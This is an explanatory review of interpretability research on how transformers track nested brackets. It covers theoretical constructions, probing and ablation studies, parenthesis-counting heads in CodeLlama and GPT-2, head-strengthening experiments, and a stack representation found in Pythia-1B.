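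Bracket strings are easier for transformers to handle when nesting depth is limited. In *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021) proved that *D* + 1 layers of hard attention can recognise Dyck-(*k*, *D*), and that two layers of soft attention can generate it. The number of digits needed for the values inside the network grows only in proportion to log *n*, where *n* is the length of the string.

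The two-layer network avoids Hahn's 1/*n* problem by normalising its vectors, which can enlarge small differences. Yao and colleagues add that it could handle unlimited depth if it also received the string's length, though they doubt that training would find this solution in practice. The claim that transformers cannot handle unlimited nesting is therefore proven for hard attention, but not for every transformer with soft attention.

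### Finding the top without storing a stack

The first layer of the two-layer network calculates depth. One head attends equally to all tokens so far, counting each opening bracket as +1 and each closing bracket as −1. If the depth at position *i* is *d<sub>i</sub>*, the head's output is *d<sub>i</sub>*/*i*. The MLP layer and normalisation then remove the division by *i* and turn the depth into a vector:

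**d**<sub>i</sub> = (cos *θ*, sin *θ*), where *θ* = arctan(*d<sub>i</sub>* / (*D* + 2 − *d<sub>i</sub>*))

Two positions at the same depth have the same vector, so the dot product of their vectors is 1. At different depths, it is less than 1 − 1/(10*D*<sup>2</sup>).

The second layer looks for the top of the stack. From position *i*, its attention score for position *j* is

20*D*<sup>2</sup> (**d**<sub>i</sub> · **d**<sub>j</sub>) + 2*o<sub>j</sub>* + *j*/*n*

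where *o<sub>j</sub>* is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for a closing one. A position at the wrong depth loses more than 2 points, and a closing bracket misses out on 2 points. The last term is never more than 1 and favours later positions. The highest score therefore goes to the latest opening bracket at the current depth.

The opening bracket with the highest score is always the top of the stack. If it had already been closed, the depth would have fallen by one, and only another opening bracket could have raised it again. That later bracket would be at the same depth, so it would have a higher score. In the example, the depth after `}` is 1, and the only opening bracket at depth 1 is `(`.

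As a program, the network does the following:

```
for each token so far:
    depth = opening brackets so far - closing brackets so far
top = latest opening bracket with the same depth as the last token
return the closing partner of top
```

The circuit gives the same answers as the stack rule, but it recomputes the top of the stack at every position instead of adding and removing brackets. Its first step resembles the averaging circuit, except that it subtracts closing brackets and doesn't depend on the length of the text.

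Yao and colleagues also trained transformers on Dyck-(8, 10) strings of up to 700 tokens. Models with at least two layers closed brackets almost perfectly at these lengths. On strings of 701 to 1,400 tokens, only models that received each position as a single number, as in the construction, remained almost perfect. Two standard ways of encoding position failed because training had not covered the later positions. A model can therefore fail on long strings even if its method for matching brackets is sound.

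### Attention patterns and the algorithm behind them

These results show that a transformer can learn the task, but not that it learns this algorithm. *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?* (Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang, 2020) reports early evidence for a stack. It describes attention patterns compatible with a stack-based recogniser, in which each position attends to the opening bracket on top of the stack.

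Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, showed that a model can solve the task without this pattern. Their argument concerns two-layer transformers whose first layer supplies only each bracket's type and depth. It starts from the fact that a matched pair such as `[]` never affects which bracket must close later.

Suppose that the next closing bracket depends on an earlier `(`, and insert *m* copies of a matched pair after it. If **u** is what one pair adds to the second layer's attention output and **v** is what the rest of the string adds, the total before normalisation is

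**v** + *m* **u**

Unless **u** is zero, the contribution from the pairs far outweighs **v** as *m* grows, and normalisation then leaves almost no trace of the `(`. The contributions of an opening bracket and its partner must therefore cancel for the model to be right at every length. Wen and colleagues call this the balance condition and prove that it is necessary and sufficient under some technical assumptions.

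The balance condition allows many attention patterns, including one that attends equally to every token. Suppose that each opening bracket adds a vector for its type and depth, and its partner subtracts the same vector. If **p**, **s** and **c** are the vectors for the round, square and curly brackets in `([]{}`, the total is

**p** + **s** − **s** + **c** − **c** = **p**

Only the unmatched bracket remains. In a longer string, the sum would contain one vector for every open bracket, and the MLP could pick out the deepest. The sum would hold the stack's full contents, even though the attention pattern would look nothing like a stack. The second layer in Yao and colleagues' construction retrieves less of the stack rule's state. Wen and colleagues trained models with attention fixed in this uniform pattern, and accuracy exceeded 99 per cent.

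To find out what ordinary training produces, they trained two-layer models with one head per layer on Dyck-(2, 4) strings of fewer than 28 tokens. All the models predicted at least 97 per cent of closing brackets correctly, but most of the attention patterns did not resemble a stack. The team compared the patterns of 40 models that differed only in their random starting weights, using the sum of squared differences between attention weights on one 16-token string:

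| Models compared | Average difference between patterns |
|---|---|
| Standard two-layer models with position information | 2.20 |
| Standard two-layer models without position information | 2.27 |
| Randomly generated attention patterns | 2.85 |
| Models with a fixed first layer that supplies type and depth | 0.24 |

The patterns in the standard models differed from one another almost as much as random patterns do. They became much more alike when the first layer was fixed (last row), so how much they can vary depends on the model's design.

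The models were also much less accurate on strings of 400 to 500 tokens, so many had not learned a method that works at every length. Among models with a fixed first layer, those that more nearly satisfied the balance condition did better on long strings. Penalising models for changing their predictions when an irrelevant balanced prefix was added improved both their accuracy on long strings and how nearly they met the condition. So the balance condition is more useful than the appearance of the attention pattern for predicting how well these models generalise.

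An orderly attention pattern can also mislead. Wen and colleagues trained a one-layer model to copy its input, and its attention head attended mainly to closing brackets. This pattern does not explain the copying, which the model can do by passing each token straight through the residual stream. The researchers object to interpreting one component, such as an attention pattern or a weight matrix, without the rest of the network, but they do not reject circuit analysis.

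### Models that do attend to the top of the stack

Other models do develop a stack-like pattern. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues trained two-layer models on Dyck-(20, 10) in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) and found solutions similar to Yao and colleagues' construction. The first layer attended broadly and calculated depth, and the second attended to the latest unmatched opening bracket.

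The task may explain the difference from Wen and colleagues' result. More methods may work well enough on short strings with two bracket types and four nesting levels than on strings with 20 types and ten levels. The two studies also encode position differently, and neither tests which difference matters.

Even for these models, the description is only approximate. Friedman and colleagues replaced the second layer's attention with a version that attends only to the highest-scoring position. The simplified model closely matched the original on strings up to the training depth. On deeper strings, the original closed about 75 per cent of brackets correctly, and the simplified model did slightly better. Describing the head as always attending to a single bracket therefore slightly overestimates the model's accuracy on these deeper strings.

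Reducing the head's queries and keys to four dimensions produced the opposite error. The simplified version's predictions still agreed almost perfectly with the original's on familiar bracket structures, but they often disagreed on new structures, where the original remained nearly perfect. The researchers found similar gaps in larger models trained to complete Java functions, whose simplified versions matched them less closely on other programming languages.

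### Quantities a probe can read and quantities the model uses

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) tested which parts of the stack's state their models use. The main models had two layers with one head each and learned Dyck-(20, 10) from 10,000 strings. When a closing bracket came at least ten tokens after its opening bracket, these models chose the right one 98.2 to 100 per cent of the time. Four further models, trained on up to 40 bracket types and 18 levels, scored above 99.8 per cent.

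The researchers trained probes on the last layer's output to predict depth, the type of bracket on top of the stack, and the distance between two brackets. Distance means the number of steps between them in the tree of nested pairs, not the number of tokens. For depth and distance, the table gives the correlation between the probe's estimate and the true value, where 1 is perfect. The probes in the last two columns were trained on shorter or shallower strings.

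| Quantity | Ordinary strings | Longer strings | Deeper strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Distance between brackets | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Type of bracket on top | 100% right | 100% right | 100% right |

Sharma and colleagues describe all three as decodable, but this overstates the result for distance. Even on ordinary strings, the distance probe had a larger squared error than always guessing the average distance would.

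The attention pattern also showed which bracket was at the top of the stack. At closing brackets, the second layer gave 98 to 99.7 per cent of its attention to the matching opening bracket. Equal attention to all tokens would have given that bracket about 1.3 per cent.

The researchers then removed the directions the probes had found, or blocked the second layer's attention to the top of the stack. As controls, they removed the same number of random directions or blocked attention to a random token.

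| Intervention | Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Change in the random control |
|---|---|---|
| Remove 2 distance directions | 0 | −19.7 |
| Remove 8 distance directions | −1.5 | −48.5 |
| Remove 32 distance directions | −45.8 | −75.1 |
| Block attention to the top of the stack | −96.7 | −1.4 |

Removing the depth directions caused no loss in the four harder models, but blocking a single attention connection left them almost unable to match distant brackets. This is strong evidence that the models use the top of the stack. Many of Wen and colleagues' models lacked this pattern, so the result applies only to models that learn this solution.

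The evidence that the models do not use depth is much weaker. In the two-layer construction, the second layer needs depth to attend to the right bracket, but the model does not need it for that purpose afterward. The probes read the vectors after this step. If the researchers also removed the depth directions at that point, little would change even in a model that had relied on depth.

Another of their experiments supports this explanation. When they removed the probes' directions from the second layer's queries and keys, the share of attention on the top of the stack fell by 78 to 89 percentage points. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the information probably helps to direct attention, although they stress in their title and main claim that the model can do without it. The experiment doesn't separate depth from distance, but changing only the stored depth before the second layer could.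 If the model uses depth as in the construction, its attention should then move to the latest opening bracket at the new depth.

Removing probe directions can also miss information that a model must use. The type of the top bracket has to pass through the residual stream to reach the output, yet removing the type probe's direction had a much smaller effect than blocking attention. The model probably also carries the type in directions that the intervention did not remove. The same problem could explain a null result for depth.

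Activation patching helped locate the lookup. The researchers replaced an opening bracket with one of another type, which made the model predict the wrong closing bracket. They then restored the original activations at the position where the model makes this prediction. This had no effect before the second layer's attention but corrected every answer after it. Restoring the activations after that step was bound to work, because nothing later brings in information from other positions. The failure before it is more informative, since it indicates that this position did not yet hold the bracket type needed for the prediction.

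These models therefore carry out the central lookup in the stack rule, probably by using depth. There is no sign that they need the rest of the stack at the same time. One further model was about as accurate but did its specialised attention in the first layer, so training does not always produce the same circuit. Sharma and colleagues did not explain that model's mechanism.

Training on ordinary text may produce only part of such a mechanism. In a small character-level model trained on Nietzsche's prose, one head raises the score of `)` when it attends to `(`, as closing a bracket requires. But the head attends to the most recent `(`, even if that bracket has already been closed. In `A (B (C) D`, it attends more to the second `(`, which is closed, than to the first, which is still open. This evidence comes from a few handwritten prompts.

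## Closing brackets in larger pretrained models

The models in the previous section had only brackets to learn. A large language model learns to close brackets along with everything else in its training text, so it may use a different method. Two studies of Python parentheses and one of mixed bracket types examine the internal workings of pretrained models, the largest of which have about 7 billion parameters.

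### Counting parentheses in CodeLlama-7b

Miller, Rai and Yao (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion*, studied CodeLlama-7b, a 32-layer model for code. One of their prompts is:

```
#print a string 1
print(str(1
```

The correct continuation is `))`, which is a single token for this model. One, three and four closing parentheses also have their own tokens, so the model has to choose how many parentheses to write in a single prediction. The comment specifies the value to print, because without it another digit would be a reasonable continuation.

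With only one type of bracket, the stack rule again reduces to counting the nesting depth, which is the number of parentheses still to close.

Each of the 168 prompts contains between 2 and 12 opening parentheses. When a line needs more than four closing parentheses, they take up several tokens, and the prompt includes all but the last token. A prompt with ten opening parentheses may therefore already contain seven closing ones and need three more.

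| Closing parentheses needed | Prompts | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 56 | 100% |
| Three | 84 | 76.2% |
| Four | 28 | 100% |

All 20 mistakes came from prompts with nine to eleven opening parentheses, while the prompts that needed four closing parentheses had at most eight opening ones. The difficulty therefore seems to depend on how many parentheses the model has to track, not how many it has to produce. An exact counter would not have this problem. The researchers suggest that counting both kinds of parenthesis and subtracting is harder for the model when the numbers are large. A rough estimate of depth, like the average in the weight-sparse model, could also fail on such prompts, but the researchers did not test for one.

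The logit lens can show where in the model the right number of closing parentheses appears. It converts the residual stream after a given layer into logits as though no layers remained. When two closing parentheses were needed, `))` typically entered the top ten tokens at layer 18 and ranked first at layer 25. The tokens for three and four parentheses ranked first only in the final layers. The logit lens detects information only once it is in the form the output uses, so earlier layers may already hold the number in another form.

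The researchers also measured how much each part of the model raised the right token above the token with one parenthesis fewer. Attention mattered more than the MLP layers, and most of its effect came from a few heads in the last layers. Two heads stood out when the answer was `))`, but they behaved differently on the other prompts:

| Closing parentheses needed | Number promoted by head 30.0 | Number promoted by head 27.24 |
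|---|---|---|
| Two | Two | Two |
| Three | Three | Two |
| Four | Four | Two |

Head 27.24 is therefore one of the most helpful heads when the answer is two, but it works against the right answer when that answer is three or four.

Both heads attend mainly to the name of the innermost function call that is still open. Miller and colleagues conclude that both track the parentheses correctly, but that head 27.24 then connects this information to the wrong token, which they call "incorrect knowledge association".

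Head 30.0 could find the answer just by attending to that name. In `print(str(str(1`, the innermost call is the third one open, and the line needs three closing parentheses. If an earlier layer had recorded the depth at that name, the head would only need to copy it. This is an inference, because an attention pattern does not show what a head copies. The evidence that head 27.24 keeps count is weaker still, since a head that always promotes the same token does not need to count. The researchers did not ablate either head or change the information it receives.

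### Sound and faulty components

Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, extended this work to seven models. Their prompts were simpler. Each had a comment, a three-digit number and one to four open calls, such as `print(str(str(str(691`, with no parentheses closed yet. Every model was almost perfect when the answer was one or two, but not when it was three or four:

| Model | Three needed | Four needed |
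|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 49% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 93% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 88% | 0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 0% | 0% |
| Llama2-7b | 100% | 1% |
| CodeLlama-7b | 98% | 87% |
| Pythia-6.9b | 100% | 83% |

GPT-2 XL, the largest of the four GPT-2 models, never gave the right answer when three closing brackets were needed, while the smallest was right about half the time, so size alone does not explain these results.

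The researchers looked for the cause in the components that directly affect the output. Apart from a final normalisation, the logit of a token *t* is a sum over components:

logit(*t*) = Σ<sub>c</sub> **h**<sub>c</sub> · **u**<sub>t</sub>

Here **h**<sub>c</sub> is the output of component *c* at the last position, and **u**<sub>t</sub> is the vector the model uses to score token *t*. Each term is the amount one head or neuron adds to the token's score. A component is correct on a prompt if it gives the correct token at least as high a score as each of the other three.

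Rai and colleagues count a component as part of a "sound" mechanism if it scores at least 70 per cent on more than one of the four tasks. One task is not enough, because a head that always promotes `))` would be right whenever two closing brackets are needed but wrong otherwise. They count less reliable components as parts of "faulty" mechanisms, although many of these are accurate on a single task.

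Of CodeLlama's 1,024 heads, 27 met the standard for accuracy on one task, six on two tasks and only one, head 30.0, on all four. By itself, head 30.0 was almost always right, slightly better than the full model's average of 96 per cent. In Llama2-7b, the general model from which Meta developed CodeLlama, head 30.0 was accurate only when two or three closing brackets were needed.

Neurons generalise less than attention heads, and no neuron in any model was accurate on more than two tasks. A neuron always writes the same vector **v**, multiplied by an activation *m* that depends on the prompt, so it adds *m* (**v** · **u**<sub>t</sub>) to the score of token *t*. Of the four tokens, the one with the largest value of **v** · **u**<sub>t</sub> ranks first when *m* is positive, and the one with the smallest value ranks first when *m* is negative. The other two can never rank first, whatever the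 prompt. An attention head does not have this limit because it can write different vectors on different prompts.

One neuron in layer 19 of CodeLlama promotes different tokens depending on whether its activation is negative or positive. Its average activation was −1.04 when one closing parenthesis was needed, which promoted `)`, and +1.29 when four were needed, which promoted `))))`. But the positive activation also promoted `)))`. The researchers call this "noisy promotion" and found it throughout the models. In a second test, they counted a component as promoting a token if the token's score was at least half that of the component's highest-scoring token in the whole vocabulary. Some components usually promoted the right token when it was needed, but all of these also often promoted it when it wasn't.

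**How a model can be wrong despite a good head.** The following numbers are invented, for a prompt that needs four closing parentheses:

| Source | Added to `)))` | Added to `))))` |
|---|---|---|
| One sound head | 1 | 4 |
| All other components | 10 | 6 |
| Total | 11 | 10 |

The sound head adds 3 more to the correct token's score than to the wrong token's, but the other heads together add 4 more to the wrong token's, so the model makes a mistake. If the sound head's output were 1.5 times as large, the correct token would score 12 and the wrong one 11.5, and the model would be right. On this account, the model already contains the information it needs but gives it too little weight.

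### Strengthening the reliable heads

Rai and colleagues tested this idea with a method called RASTEER. It ranks heads by the number of tasks on which they are accurate. Among heads with the same number, it ranks higher those that more reliably promote a token when it is right and not when it is wrong. It then multiplies the output of the highest-ranked heads by a number between 1.1 and 2. It uses the same heads for every prompt and applies the change at every token position.

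In GPT-2 XL, strengthening five heads raised accuracy from 0 to 100 per cent when three closing parentheses were needed. Strengthening ten heads gave nearly the same result for four parentheses. With 60 heads strengthened, every model reached about 100 per cent on every task, except GPT-2 Small, which still failed when four parentheses were needed. The researchers could not explain this exception, because GPT-2 Medium succeeded even though it had no more heads that were accurate on that task than GPT-2 Small. Strengthening neurons alone had little or no effect in the smaller models.

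Strengthening the heads succeeded on all four tasks. If the heads had always favoured `))))`, strengthening them would have fixed one task and damaged the others, but accuracy for one and two parentheses remained almost perfect. As a group, the strengthened heads must therefore respond to something that differs between the tasks.

A head classed as sound may be responding to the length of the line rather than the number of open parentheses. All prompts for one task have the same structure and differ only in the number they print, and each extra call makes the prompt longer. A prompt such as `print(1, 2, 3, str(691` would help to distinguish these possibilities, because it needs only two closing parentheses but is about as long as a prompt that needs four. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic prompts may exaggerate how well the method works.

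They also checked whether the change harmed other coding skills, using HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python programming problems. Strengthening 20 heads raised Llama2-7b's score from 11.6 to 17.1 per cent and changed the scores of CodeLlama and Pythia-6.9b by less than one point. Strengthening up to 60 heads lowered the scores of CodeLlama and Pythia-6.9b by between 1 and 1.5 points.

A comparison with activation patching showed that strengthening an important head does not always help. For each task, the researchers used patching to find the heads that most affected the answer, then strengthened them. This worked about as well as RASTEER in the models with more than a billion parameters, but not in the smaller ones. In GPT-2 Medium, strengthening ten heads chosen by RASTEER gave almost perfect accuracy when four closing parentheses were needed. Also strengthening five heads that patching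 had identified at earlier positions reduced accuracy to 4 per cent. Those five heads probably pass information to later components, which may not work properly when that information is too strong.

Pythia-6.9b also seems to have more than one way to get the answer. The two methods each chose five heads, only one of which was the same. Strengthening either set, even without the shared head, raised accuracy to about 100 per cent. Removing one set might therefore have little effect, as with backup heads, and a search for a single small circuit could miss half of the explanation.

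### Mixed brackets in Pythia-1B

Counting is not enough when the text contains several types of bracket. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) tested Pythia-1B on Dyck strings with two or four bracket types. The model has 16 layers, each with eight heads and one MLP, or 144 components in total. Its training text included source code, but it had no specific training on these strings.

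The researchers scored the model only at positions where the next token in the string was a closing bracket. With four types, its first choices were:

| First choice | Share of positions |
|---|---|
| The right closing bracket | 59.5% |
| Another closing bracket | 6.0% |
| An opening bracket | 31.0% |
| Something else | 3.5% |

Most of the model's errors are legal under the rules of nesting. After `( [`, for example, the test string might continue with `]`, but `(` would also be legal. An opening bracket was legal at 89 per cent of the scored positions, and opening brackets made up 77 per cent of the errors. When only the four closing brackets were compared, the model ranked the right one first at 86 per cent of positions. The lower figure therefore mostly reflects whether the model predicts that a bracket will close, and the 86 per cent shows how often it picks the right closing bracket.

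Any one opening bracket is still a poor guess. Where opening and closing a bracket were both legal, the program that generated the strings closed one 55 per cent of the time. If it chose the four opening brackets equally often, each had a probability of about 11 per cent. A model that had learned these frequencies would always rank the correct closing bracket first.

The 86 per cent is also better than the model would achieve with the simplest shortcut, matching the most recent opening bracket. The shortcut always works when the closing bracket comes directly after that opening bracket, which should be true of about 55 per cent of closing brackets in these strings. For the rest, that bracket has already been closed, and its type is right only about a quarter of the time. By this estimate, the shortcut would be right at about two thirds of positions, so Pythia-1B probably has some information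 about earlier brackets that are still open.

### Five stages of the Pythia-1B circuit

To find the circuit, Ji and colleagues first set each component's output to zero in turn. They also started from an ablated model and restored components one at a time until it recovered 80 per cent of the normal logit difference between the right closing bracket and a wrong one. On strings with two bracket types, 13 components were enough. Further tests, including probes and patching along single connections, led them to assign roles to 26 components:

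| Stage | Components |
|---|---|
| Encode the current token | The MLP and all eight heads in layer 0 |
| Update the stack code | The MLPs in layers 1 to 5; heads 1.1, 2.1 and 2.5 |
| Read the required type | Heads 7.2, 7.4, 7.5, 9.4 and 14.1 |
| Map the type to a closing bracket | The MLP in layer 11 |
| Shape the final prediction | The MLPs in layers 13 to 15 |

The stack code is a set of directions in the residual stream that together describe which brackets are open. If the open brackets have types *t*<sub>1</sub>, …, *t<sub>d</sub>*, from the outermost to the innermost, the code is approximately

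Σ<sub>i</sub> (**o**<sub>i</sub> + **e**<sub>i,t<sub>i</sub></sub>)

The vector **o**<sub>i</sub> indicates that place *i* on the stack is occupied, and **e**<sub>i,t</sub> indicates the type of bracket there. For `([`, the sum includes vectors for a round bracket in the first place and a square bracket in the second. For `([]`, it includes only the vectors for the first place. Each token position has its own description of the stack, so the model doesn't have to delete anything.

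The four type vectors for each place sum to zero, so they span three directions. Occupancy adds one more, so each place needs four directions, and six places need 24.

In the main test, the researchers removed these 24 stack directions from the outputs of the eight components in the second stage. Closing-bracket accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4 to 14.8 per cent. When they removed random sets of 24 directions instead, accuracy stayed between 58.4 and 62.6 per cent, so the fall to 14.8 per cent is specific to the stack directions.

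But accuracy falls both when the model chooses the wrong type of bracket and when it opens another one, so this result does not show which happened. Removing the code takes away information about occupancy as well as type, which could make the model less likely to close any bracket. The logit difference between the right closing bracket and a wrong one is a better measure of the effect on type. It fell to 37 per cent of its normal value, so the model lost much, but not all, of its information about type.

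The effects on logit difference and accuracy can differ considerably. Removing the stack directions from the layer 2 MLP alone reduced the logit difference by 18 per cent but left accuracy almost unchanged. Removing them from the layer 3 MLP reduced the logit difference by 23 per cent and accuracy by 19 percentage points.

The researchers also removed three directions that distinguish the four closing brackets in the output. Removing them from 15 later components lowered accuracy to 39.3 per cent, while accuracy stayed above 60 per cent in random controls. This supports the later part of the circuit, where the model turns the required bracket type into a closing bracket.

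### How exact the stack code is

Pythia-1B's representation of open brackets is less precise than a program's stack, or at least harder to read. Probes at layer 5 identified the type of the outermost open bracket 79 per cent of the time, but the type of the fourth only 50 per cent. Removing the stack directions reduced these figures to 45 and 21 per cent. Guessing would be right about 25 per cent of the time.

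The retrieval step is also less exact than in the small models trained on Dyck strings, whose attention went almost entirely to the matching opening bracket. Head 14.1, one of the heads that read the required type, attended most to the matching bracket in only 18 per cent of cases when that bracket was 2 to 24 tokens away. But its attention did depend on bracket type. When the researchers replaced the key at the matching position with one from a different type of opening bracket, the average attention there fell from 0.18 to 0.06.

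Some of the roles in the table have weaker support than the stack code. Setting the outputs of all eight heads in layer 0 to zero lowered the logit difference by 1.78, about half its normal value of 3.56. Replacing their outputs with the average for each position lowered it by only 0.14. On these strings, the later layers therefore seem to rely mainly on an output that hardly changes from one string to another. This would be unexpected if the heads provided essential information about the current brackets.

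Removing head 7.4 or 7.5 from the fully trained model slightly improved the logit difference on strings with two bracket types, although both heads belong to the stage that reads the required type. The last three MLPs also tend to make the right answer less likely. Removing the three closing-bracket directions from any one of them raised accuracy by 2.5 to 2.8 percentage points.

Ji and colleagues also tested how much of the computation the named quantities cover. They kept only directions for the current token, the stack, the position and the answer in the outputs of 24 components, which preserved 76 per cent of the logit difference. A control that kept the directions in which each output varied most preserved 90 per cent, using 128 directions for each MLP and 64 for each head. The named directions numbered between 70 and 190 per component. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence for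 the proposed algorithm than the removal of the stack code, where removing random directions had almost no effect.

The code also seems to matter in natural text, where removing it reduced accuracy on 177 closing brackets from 83.6 to 58.2 per cent. Accuracy fell more on the matching set of artificial Dyck strings, from 60.1 to 20.9 per cent. Words and punctuation can help the model predict a closing bracket in natural text, so it may depend less on the stack. The sample is small, and the researchers identified the circuit only on Dyck strings.

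### Stack codes and competing components

Of the three studies, the Pythia-1B study gives the best evidence that a model represents a quantity like the one in the stack rule. Pythia-1B represents several open brackets by place and type, and its answers depend on that representation. The 7-billion-parameter models appear less orderly, with a few reliable heads and many components that favour the wrong number of parentheses.

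The methods may partly explain this contrast. Both parenthesis studies focused on components that directly change the final logits, so they could have missed a stack code in earlier layers. Head 30.0 must get its information about the number of open calls from somewhere. Pythia-1B has several heads that add evidence for the right bracket and late MLPs that oppose it. A model could hold a fairly good stack code and still answer wrongly because other components outweigh the heads that read it.

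The tasks also differ because only the one with mixed brackets requires more than the nesting depth. Testing CodeLlama on lines such as `print([str(1), (2` would make the tasks more similar. The next brackets there should be `)])`, but the depth determines only how many brackets are needed, not their types.

Researchers could also directly test where head 30.0 gets its answer. They could take a prompt with three open calls and, just before layer 30, replace the vector at the innermost function name with the corresponding vector from a prompt with two. If the head copies a nesting depth stored in that vector, it should promote `))` instead of `)))`, even though the line still has three open parentheses.
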